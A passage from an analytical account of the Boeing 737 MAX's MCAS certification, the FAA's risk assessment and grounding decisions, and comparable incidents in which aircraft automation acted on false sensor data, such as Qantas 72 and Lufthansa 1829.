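The permitted rates are tiny, but they add up over the hours a fleet flies. Airlines had nearly 400 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model. If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a realistic figure for a short-haul airliner, the fleet flies 1.2 million hours a year.

| Rating of a failure | Failures allowed per year in this fleet | Average time between failures |
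|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1,200 | 7 hours |
| Major | 12 | 1 month |
| Hazardous | 0.12 | 8 years |
| Catastrophic | 0.0012 | 830 years |

Twelve false activations a year would be acceptable if each one meant only a minute of extra work, but if one crew in 12 failed to recover, they would cause an average of one crash a year.

The MAX's actual record can be estimated in the same way. Airlines flew it for 22 months before the grounding. The fleet grew from nothing to nearly 400 aircraft, so an average of 200 is a reasonable guess, and

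200 × 3,000 × 22/12 = 1.1 million hours

In that time two vanes are known to have set off MCAS falsely, a rate of about 1.8 per million hours. Boeing had wrongly rated this failure "major", which allowed ten per million hours, so the vanes were about five times better than its assessment required. They were also about 1,800 times worse than a catastrophic rating would have allowed. The number of hours is a rough estimate, but the vanes would still have met the "major" standard and missed the catastrophic one if the true number were half or double that.

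A design that compared both vanes would have done far better. If each vane gives a false reading 1.8 times in a million hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of both doing so in the same hour is

(1.8 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

This probability is well within the limit for a catastrophic failure. The real probability would be higher because ice, for example, can affect both vanes at once. The MAX already had the second vane, so a stricter rating would mostly have required different software.

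### A new design and an old assessment

Boeing had a good opportunity to correct the rating in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Its pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator and, according to the NTSB, decided the rating should stay the same.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures for any version of the software requirements after Revision C. Boeing had analyzed Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

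Boeing explained that high speed was the critical condition, so extending MCAS to low speeds could not make things worse. This is partly right, since the larger movement had about the same effect at low speed as the smaller one at high speed. But Boeing considered only how hard MCAS could push and ignored how much more easily a false reading could set it off without the g-force trigger.

### Boeing employees as the FAA's inspectors

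US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, Boeing had a unit of its own employees who checked and approved Boeing's work for the FAA. The unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787. It assigned two technical staff to each program, and some of them were new to the work.

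At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, which describe how a manufacturer will show that it meets the rules. It handed over more as the project went on. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval of MCAS to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

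Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But the FAA had to choose which parts of the MAX to examine itself, and MCAS did not look like an obvious choice because Boeing had rated its failure as major, described it as an addition to speed trim and used a similar function on the tanker. The low rating probably reduced the chance that anyone outside Boeing would check whether the rating was too low.

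The evidence on whether Boeing pressured its approvers is mixed. The panel reported signs of undue pressure on employees who did certification work on the MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, also found evidence of undue pressure in Boeing's unit during those years, but none of those findings related directly to the MAX, as Insurance Journal reported. Neither review showed that anyone had pressured an employee to approve MCAS.

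Boeing's procedures also discouraged its approvers from consulting the FAA. Approvers had to try to resolve questions within the unit first, and could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify the FAA's documented methods. They then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. These rules would have made it difficult for an engineer to raise a vague worry about a four-second assumption.

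### How little the FAA saw

The FAA first learned about MCAS piecemeal. At a technical meeting in May 2012, Boeing showed the FAA 482 slides that mentioned MCAS in two lines, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). Those lines presented it as a small change to an existing system that worked only at higher speeds.

The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and it arrived when the aircraft was about to begin its official certification flights, too late for the agency to influence the design. The assumptions about pilots were in Boeing's internal documents, and the description of MCAS was spread over several papers, many of them revised from papers on the 737 NG. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned key details of MCAS, including which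 signals it used and the limits of its authority, from the documents Boeing submitted.

The FAA's flight test staff knew about the 2016 redesign, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents that described it in detail, according to the inspector general's findings reported in The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, nearly two years after certifying the aircraft and more than two months after Lion Air 610 crashed. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that they had never had a full picture of MCAS before then, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

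The FAA had nevertheless approved the rating. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019) that the FAA had accepted Boeing's hazard classifications and used them to judge whether the design could handle failures safely.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, because a proper review of such an unusual use of the stabilizer would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. This is plausible, but FAA engineers would have started from the agency's own guidance, including its assumptions that pilots react within four seconds and trim immediately. They might well have questioned the use of a single vane and still accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

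### Whether Boeing followed the rules

Boeing and the FAA have both maintained that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, partly supports them. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reported. For instance, the guidance did not properly cover adding new technology to an old aircraft.

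Boeing said in 2020 that it had made substantial changes and was committed to transparency with the FAA, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The Transportation Department, answering for the FAA, blamed ineffective communication with Boeing for the FAA's incomplete understanding of the changes to MCAS. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, but the auditors still doubted that the FAA's supervision of Boeing's unit could identify the next serious risk.

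The House committee replied that if an aircraft that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. This is a fair reply, but the committee was conceding that Boeing had complied, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure of that. The panel agreed that Boeing and the FAA had correctly treated the MAX as a new version of an old aircraft, but it could not determine how Boeing had met the current rule on autopilots, because the MAX's autopilot stays on when the stick shaker activates. On Ethiopian 302, the captain engaged the autopilot with the stick shaker running.

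The panel also thought that MCAS and related functions might count as a stall identification system, although Boeing had always presented MCAS as a handling aid. FAA guidance says that a system that identifies a stall by pushing the nose down should not activate falsely because of a single failure. If MCAS was such a system, a single vane would have been unacceptable whatever the hazard rating. The panel asked the FAA to investigate but did not claim to have found a violation.

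The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make Boeing redo the relevant assessments with all the alerts included, and to require the same of other manufacturers, who could have made the same assumptions under the same guidance. It also wanted a tested method for predicting how pilots respond to failures. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design, and the FAA still did not require one when it certified the MAX in 2017.

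## Why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash

After Lion Air 610 crashed, Boeing and the FAA had evidence of how airline pilots would cope with a false MCAS activation. In the 132 days before Ethiopian 302 took off, Boeing told pilots how to stop the nose-down movements and began rewriting the software, and the FAA estimated how many more crashes the fault would cause. Airlines flew the MAX throughout, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more.

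### Three messages in five days

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what Boeing and the FAA told pilots in early November 2018.

| Document | What it contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's operations manual bulletin, 6 November | A false angle of attack can make the trim system push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. The thumb switches stop and reverse this, but it can restart five seconds after the pilot releases them. It keeps recurring until the crew uses both cutout switches. | The name MCAS, and what the function was for |
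| FAA emergency airworthiness directive, 7 November | An order to use the Runaway Stabilizer checklist if the trim moves uncommanded and any one of several listed signs appears. A warning that one false sensor could lead to "possible impact with terrain". | The name MCAS, any reference to Lion Air 610, and any required training |
| Boeing's message to 737 customers, 10 November | MCAS by name, with its trigger, the speed and size of its movements, and its repetition | Any reference to Lion Air 610, and a clear statement that MCAS relied on one vane |

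The FAA made Boeing's advice legally binding on airlines by issuing an airworthiness directive. The agency added in a note that pilots could use the electric trim to take the load off the control column before cutting power to the trim motor. The Ethiopian crew only partly completed this optional step.

Boeing's bulletin also listed the angle-of-attack disagree alert among the possible signs, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Airlines had to infer from this phrase that the alert did not work on aircraft without that option.

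The FAA's draft directive had named MCAS. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, told the committee that the agency had deleted the name because it appeared nowhere in the pilots' manuals and might confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA wanted pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not to diagnose MCAS. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the name out of a checklist, which should be short, but not out of the background explanation, which pilots read on the ground. The name was missing from the manuals only because Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove the entry.

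Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist who testified to the committee, thought the directive was clearly insufficient. She wrote that the signs it listed were not specific to MCAS and differed from those of the runaway described in the checklist. Representative Anthony Brown pressed Boeing on the same mismatch in October 2019. According to the hearing record (House Transportation Committee, 2020), Boeing's chief engineer for airliners agreed that an MCAS movement goes to a certain position and stops. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, answered that it was "still a continuous movement, but it can happen multiple times", which a pilot would have had to work out while the stick shaker was running.

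Boeing sent the message of 10 November after many airlines asked for more information. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS from it. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One official called MCAS "just a little bit of software". He denied that a single failure could defeat it, because he counted the trained pilot as part of the system. He expected the software changes in about six weeks.

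### The FAA's December analysis

The FAA uses a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), to judge the danger of a fault in aircraft already in service. An engineer estimates how often the fault will occur, what share of those faults will end in a crash, and how many people will be in each crash, then multiplies the three to get the expected deaths. The FAA completed its analysis of MCAS on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal, and a review board in its Seattle office considered it on 11 December.

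The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) describes a correct response as following the directive and reacting within 10 seconds amid the alarms. On these assumptions, the FAA projected 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not repair MCAS. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which means about one crash every two years, while *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco Eagle, 2019) gives it as about 45.

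The review board's form, reproduced in the record of a December 2019 hearing by the House Transportation Committee (2020), lists 2,920.9 expected deaths, or about 190 per crash. The FAA allowed for five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board, so it must have assumed about 180 people on each aircraft.

If the crew's response was all that stood between a false activation and a crash, the number of activations the FAA expected follows from the result:

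15.4 / 0.01 = 1,540

If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, which gives

144,000 / 1,540 ≈ 94

or one false activation for every 94 years of flying by a single aircraft. This rate can be checked against what happened. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387. An average of 310 aircraft flying for 132 days amounts to 112 aircraft-years, so the FAA's figures imply about 1.2 false activations. There was one, on Ethiopian 302. A single event cannot prove much, but the FAA's estimate of how often vanes would fail seems to have been about right.

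The analysis's estimate of how crews would respond was much less certain, and its result depends directly on that estimate. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019, seven months after the analysis. At the same rate, a fleet averaging about 400 aircraft would have about 2.5 false activations in that time.

| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one crash before July 2019 |
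|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 3 | 513 | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

The last column is a rough estimate, and a 45-year fleet life would reduce the expected activations by a third. But it shows that, on its own assumption about crew failures, the FAA was accepting a risk of about 1 in 40 that another aircraft would crash if the MAX kept flying until the repair. If one crew in ten failed, the risk was more than 1 in 5.

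By December 2018 two crews had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in the first two would be about 2 percent. Neither crew had received the FAA's directive, so the one-in-100 assumption depended on a few pages of instructions cutting the failure rate from the observed one in two to one in 100.

The FAA had no test showing such an improvement. Boeing's 2012 simulator test, which the FAA had apparently never seen, suggested the opposite, because the slower of the two test pilots would have failed by the FAA's own 10-second measure. The House committee also cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock.

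### Precise answers from rough guesses

Congress ordered a review of the FAA's risk assessment method after the crashes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews respond. When data were missing, FAA engineers mostly relied on their own judgment. The nuclear industry, by contrast, breaks an operator's task into small steps, assigns each step an error rate, often from simulator data, and adjusts it for training, fatigue and stress.

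The panel also wanted the FAA to model how one failure can raise the probability of another. If the first failure makes the second more likely, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent understates the risk. On the MAX, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off the alarms that distracted the crew, so an estimate based on how pilots handle an ordinary trim runaway would be too optimistic.

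The FAA refused to discuss its MAX analysis with the panel, so it is not known how the agency arrived at one in 100. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a different case that may help explain the figure. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, recalled asking several FAA pilots how often crews would mishandle a particular failure. Their answers varied hugely, so he chose a middle value, which was also one in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

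According to the same article, the panel found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no regular training in it. The panel's 13 recommendations included independent review of the analyses and guidance on handling uncertain inputs. A table of results for different crew failure rates, like the one above, would have been a first step toward handling that uncertainty.

Even this crude method gave a clear warning. Under the FAA's guideline, a fleet risk above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive, and the estimate of 15.4 was 770 times that. But the FAA had already issued its directive in November, so the guideline did not require it to do more. The National Academies note that under the FAA's criteria, a foreseeable single failure that could be catastrophic makes an aircraft's condition unsafe, whatever the calculated risk. The FAA therefore didn't need the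 estimate to know that the MAX had to change, but it still had to decide whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime.

### The FAA's case for waiting

An FAA spokesman defended the decision by saying that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they use conservative assumptions, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Assuming that 99 crews in 100 would succeed was not conservative, though he may be right about the method in general. The total of 15 crashes does overstate the risk the FAA was accepting, because nobody proposed leaving MCAS unrepaired for 30 years. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said the FAA "rolled the dice", as Koenig reported for the Associated Press, and the risk over seven months is a fairer basis for judging that charge.

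Dickson argued in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But he later acknowledged in written answers that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty vane had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that by the time of the directive it had decided that MCAS needed a design change. In Senate testimony, Jacobsen (2024), a former FAA engineer, called the design flaw "immediately obvious" after the crash and said he had learned a few days later that MCAS used only one vane. He was speaking with hindsight, but his account fits the directive, in which the FAA described a false reading from a single sensor setting off repeated nose-down commands.

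Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, gave the fullest defense of keeping the aircraft in service in an interview with the committee's staff. He said that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them until the software was ready. When asked whether he saw serious red flags in the single sensor, the missing risk assessment of the redesigned MCAS and the broken disagree alert, he said no. He also said he did not know the details of the December analysis.

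This confidence lasted into 2019, even as the FAA learned more. On 17 December 2018, Boeing told the agency that its failure analysis had not covered the case of false data from a single vane, but that the omission broke no rule. An FAA office in Seattle then reviewed MCAS, and its draft report of 8 February also found no violation. Six days later, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

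Boeing wrote to the FAA on 30 January that MCAS made no difference to pilots' knowledge, skills or flight safety. It proposed Level A training, the lowest grade, which is only for differences that pilots can safely forget. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal but doubted that the change would qualify.

In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents had followed its own risk process, according to HSToday. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the review also found the FAA's guidance out of date and its data on human performance lacking. The FAA's risk process let it treat an untested guess about pilots as a reason to keep the aircraft flying.

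### The grounding

China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after Ethiopian 302 crashed. By 12 March, the authorities in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had done the same. None of them had data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders. They acted because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months of each other, both minutes after take-off.

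On 11 March the FAA told other countries that it had no data from which to draw conclusions about similarities between the two crashes. On the evening of 12 March, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had provided data to justify a grounding. The inspector general later found that the FAA had delayed grounding the aircraft to get more detailed data, and had not overridden any recommendation from its own staff.

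The FAA's December analysis gave it a reason to act sooner. If only one crew in 100 failed to handle an MCAS malfunction, the chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March was about 1 in 80. A second crash so much like the first therefore suggested that more crews would fail than the FAA had assumed. The FAA could not yet be sure that MCAS had caused the second crash, but it did not need certainty to ground the aircraft as a precaution.

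Evidence from Boeing changed the FAA's mind. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff called Bahrami and showed him the two aircraft's flight paths overlaid. The paths were similar, and newly refined satellite data supported the comparison. Boeing had also found a flap actuator, part of the mechanism that moves the flaps, at the crash site in its retracted position, so MCAS could have been active. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him that they needed to ground the fleet.

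The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. It covered the 74 MAX aircraft operated by U.S. airlines, out of 387 worldwide. The FAA and Boeing had planned simulator tests in Miami that day to see whether pilots needed anything more than a written description of MCAS.

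## Other aircraft whose automation acted on false data

Aircraft computers had moved the controls on false data before the 737 MAX, and have done so since. Most of these flights landed safely. Several involved automation that shared features with MCAS, such as a function that pilots could not override, so comparing them with the MAX crashes helps show which features contributed to the fatal outcomes.

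### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It was at 37,000 feet (11,300 m) in clear, smooth air when the nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years, and its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains in detail how the software went wrong.

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the elevators. Three primary flight control computers share this work, with one acting as master. To prevent a stall, they also push the nose down if the angle of attack gets too high. Three vanes measure the angle, one on the left of the nose and two on the right. Each vane feeds its own air data unit, which sends its readings to all three computers.

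Two minutes before the nose dropped, the first air data unit started sending false values in short spikes. It sometimes labeled the value of one measurement as another, and it did not mark the results as invalid. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. The crew heard stall and overspeed warnings, and the captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated. He compared them with the other instruments and flew by those instead. None of the cockpit messages suggested a problem with the flight controls.

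Then the computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and lost 150 feet in that time. It lost 690 feet (210 m) in all before it started to climb back. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, more gently, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first drop. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

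### How the filter worked

With three readings of the same quantity, engineers usually take the middle one, so that one wild reading has no effect. The A330's computers did this for most measurements, but not for the angle of attack. When an aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two vanes on the right can both be wrong in the same way, and they would outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of the left vane and one right vane, and kept the third reading as a check. The filter worked like this:

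1. The computers compared all three readings with the middle one 25 times a second. If a reading stayed too far from the middle for more than one second, they ignored that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as either of the two averaged readings strayed too far, the computers stopped using live data and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third reading.
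4. At all other times, they limited how fast the value could change.

These rules handled a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, one that drifted away slowly, a single spike, and most of the spikes on Qantas 72. The weakness was in the third rule, which relied on any disturbance being over after 1.2 seconds. The manufacturer, Airbus, reconstructed the first drop in a simulator and found the following sequence.

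| Time from the first spike | Left vane's reading | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 | False spike | 2.3°, held from before |
| Under 1 second | Normal again, too soon for the computers to reject the unit | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds | Second false spike, 50.6° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | Falling gradually from 26° |

The 26 degrees is the average of one false reading and one correct reading:

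(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26

The middle of the three readings would have been about 2.3 degrees, so the ordinary method would have ignored the spike. The fourth rule was meant to keep out sudden false values, but because one had already got in, the rule slowed the return to the correct value. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the spike that caused it had ended well before that.

Two protective functions responded to the 26-degree value. One guarded against a stall and added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and the other corrected the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and added 6. The total, 10 degrees, was close to the most the computers could command. A value above 30 degrees would have made them switch to a simpler mode without the first function, so a spike of more than about 58 degrees would have caused a gentler drop than the actual spike of 50.6 degrees did.

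Having three computers made no difference to this fault, because all of them ran the same filter on the same readings.

### What Airbus's engineers missed

The designers did not know about this flaw. They had first copied the filter from the smaller A320, whose version did not hold an old value for 1.2 seconds. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, a sister model with the same flight controls, the two right-hand vanes were briefly wrong at the same time and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this, and the redesign introduced the flaw. MCAS also became dangerous through a change made after flight tests.

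Airbus had anticipated in its safety assessment that a false angle of attack could lead to a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew", and rated this as hazardous. But the engineers found only one way it could happen, with two air data units sending wrong data at once, and put the probability below one in a billion flight hours. They also considered faults in a single unit, including spikes, and concluded that the filter could handle them.

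The ATSB gives several reasons for the mistake. The air data unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways it could fail. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen at most one or two on a flight. The European regulator told the investigators that an authority would not normally look closely at such a change. The ATSB thought the engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every kind of input in each mode of the filter, especially when it switched between modes. That would be reasonable for a small change to a critical part, though a huge task for a whole flight control system.

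Airbus had therefore judged the severity correctly but missed one of the causes. Boeing knew that one bad vane could set off MCAS but misjudged how severe the result would be. In my view Boeing's mistake was easier to avoid, because Boeing had already identified the cause in its own analysis, while Airbus would have had to find it first.

The flaw also took effect much less often. By the end of 2009 the A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours, and it had moved the aircraft on only one flight, Qantas 72. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure. Based on the estimate of MAX flying hours above, false MCAS activations were roughly 50 times as frequent.

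### What limited the harm

The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to have destroyed the aircraft. The computers could not have kept pushing the nose down indefinitely. After each drop, they detected a mismatch in their own calculations and handed control to one another, and after the second drop they switched to the simpler mode, which had no stall protection. Airbus had not designed this response as a defense against false spikes.

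The protections were also restricted near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds, and the filter would have rejected a false reading that lasted longer than one second. The second function worked only above 65 percent of the speed of sound, with the flaps and wheels up. In simulated approaches just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet after a false command, even when the pilots did not respond.

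The pilots could have prevented the drops only by switching off the faulty air data unit in the first two minutes. They had no reason to do so, because no message indicated that the angle of attack data was wrong and no checklist covered the situation. Airbus sent airlines a procedure on 15 October, eight days after the accident. Boeing also took eight days to issue its first bulletin after Lion Air 610 crashed.

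Pilots soon had to use the Airbus procedure, when the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. The crew switched off the air data part of the unit after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The switch removed the danger but did not stop the unit's other false data, so Airbus revised the procedure a week later. The instruction was easier to follow than the one MAX pilots received, because it named a specific fault message and the unit to switch off. Afterwards, the crew had nothing left to correct. The Ethiopian crew cut the power 38 seconds after the first MCAS command, which is not much slower, but by then the stabilizer was far out of position.

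### Malaysia Airlines 124

Three years earlier, on 1 August 2005, a fault had pushed up the nose of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) reports that the crew saw a low-airspeed message, and that the speed display then showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and to a stall at the same time. The autopilot raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet and slowed until the stick shaker went off. The crew disconnected the autopilot, stabilized the aircraft and returned to Perth with no injuries on board.

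The 777 gets most of its motion data from a single unit containing six accelerometers, which sense changes in speed and direction. One of them had failed in 2001, and the software had excluded it. On this flight a second one failed, and the software started using the first again without checking for the earlier failure.

*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) examines the software side of the accident. A system built to keep working when parts fail can hide those failures from the people who maintain it. The unit had flown for four years with a dead accelerometer, which nobody needed to replace because the spare parts kept the unit working.

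The crew had no checklist for what happened, and the designers had thought this failure impossible, according to Defense Daily's trade commentary *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment*. RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth* reports that the FAA ordered airlines to replace the software.

### Lufthansa 1829

Qantas 72 had one bad sensor, which the two good ones should have outvoted, but on Lufthansa 1829 two sensors went bad and outvoted the third. The Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 passengers. About eight minutes into the flight, one angle-of-attack vane stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later another stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

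Neither value is alarming in a climb, and the flight went on normally for several minutes. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle close to the speed of sound, so Airbus's computers lower their stall-protection limit as the Mach number rises. Near 31,000 feet, the limit fell below the frozen readings. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

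The aircraft lost 4,000 feet in about a minute, but nobody was hurt. According to the BFU, the protection kept counteracting the pilots' inputs until they switched off two of the three air data units, which put the flight controls into a mode without it. Full back stick had not been enough to correct the descent, according to an account quoted in a pilots' forum post, *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*. The European regulator later issued an emergency directive.

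Taking the middle of the three readings would have protected Qantas 72, but it fails here. If the true angle was 3 degrees, for example, the readings were 3, 4.2 and 4.6, and the middle one was false. No rule for choosing among three readings can help when two are wrong and agree. Airbus had listed this danger in the A330's safety assessment and called it extremely improbable. That holds if the two failures are independent, but ice or trapped water can block two vanes on the same flight.

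Blocked angle-of-attack sensors had already led to a fatal accident six years earlier. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a technical flight crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking how the aircraft behaved at low speed, at a relatively low altitude, and did not know that ice had blocked the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They waited for the low-speed protection to act, but it never did because the readings were frozen. By then the computers had trimmed the stabilizer fully nose-up, and when the crew added thrust to recover, the nose rose too far to control. This crash differs from the others because the automation failed to act, but it shows that a disaster can happen even with three sensors.

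### Turkish Airlines 1951

The closest parallel to the MAX crashes involved an earlier version of the 737. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board investigated the crash.

A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The 737 has two, but the autothrottle on this aircraft used only the left one. At about 1,950 feet, the left altimeter started to read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle therefore closed the throttles, as it is supposed to do just before the wheels touch the runway. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell.

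The crew had reason not to notice the low engine power, because they would have expected it on this approach. Controllers had brought the aircraft in above the normal approach path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. The stick shaker went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled them back to idle. By the time the crew had full power, the aircraft had stalled too low to recover.

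The Dutch investigators also criticized the crew, who should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet stable. But the pilots' handbook had no procedure for a faulty radio altimeter in flight. The same false reading had occurred on two of the aircraft's eight previous landings, and those crews had landed safely. The Lion Air crew also died facing a fault that an earlier crew had survived in the same aircraft.

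### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún, Mexico, to Newark, New Jersey, at 35,000 feet in clear weather and smooth air (Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025*, 2026, a copy of the NTSB's text). The nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants were injured, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida (Just Helicopters' *Passengers sue Airbus after sudden altitude drop on JetBlue flight*, which summarizes the NTSB's preliminary report).

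The autopilot stayed on throughout. JetBlue told the FAA that the flight data pointed to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and that it had replaced the unit, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. These computers, made by the French company Thales, turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons.

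Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the ELACs rely on. On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, the European regulator issued an emergency directive for the A319, A320 and A321. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that airlines had to install "serviceable" ELACs. In the directive, the regulator warned that the worst case was an uncommanded elevator movement. More than half of the A320-family aircraft in service needed a software change, according to an Australian Financial Review report quoted in the forum thread *EASA emergency airworthiness directive for A319/320/321 fleet 28Nov 2025*.

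The FAA had issued its directive sooner after Lion Air 610, within nine days, but that directive only told pilots to use an existing checklist and left MCAS unchanged. The European directive required airlines to fix the aircraft, although nobody had died. That fix was also easier, because airlines could quickly install software or computers known to be good, whereas the MAX had no earlier version of MCAS to go back to.

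Investigators have not settled the cause of the JetBlue event. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French bureau BEA, cites preliminary US information that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when one computer takes over from the other. It does not mention radiation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus have used the notice to support their case. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during switchovers across its fleet, but nobody has yet proved this.

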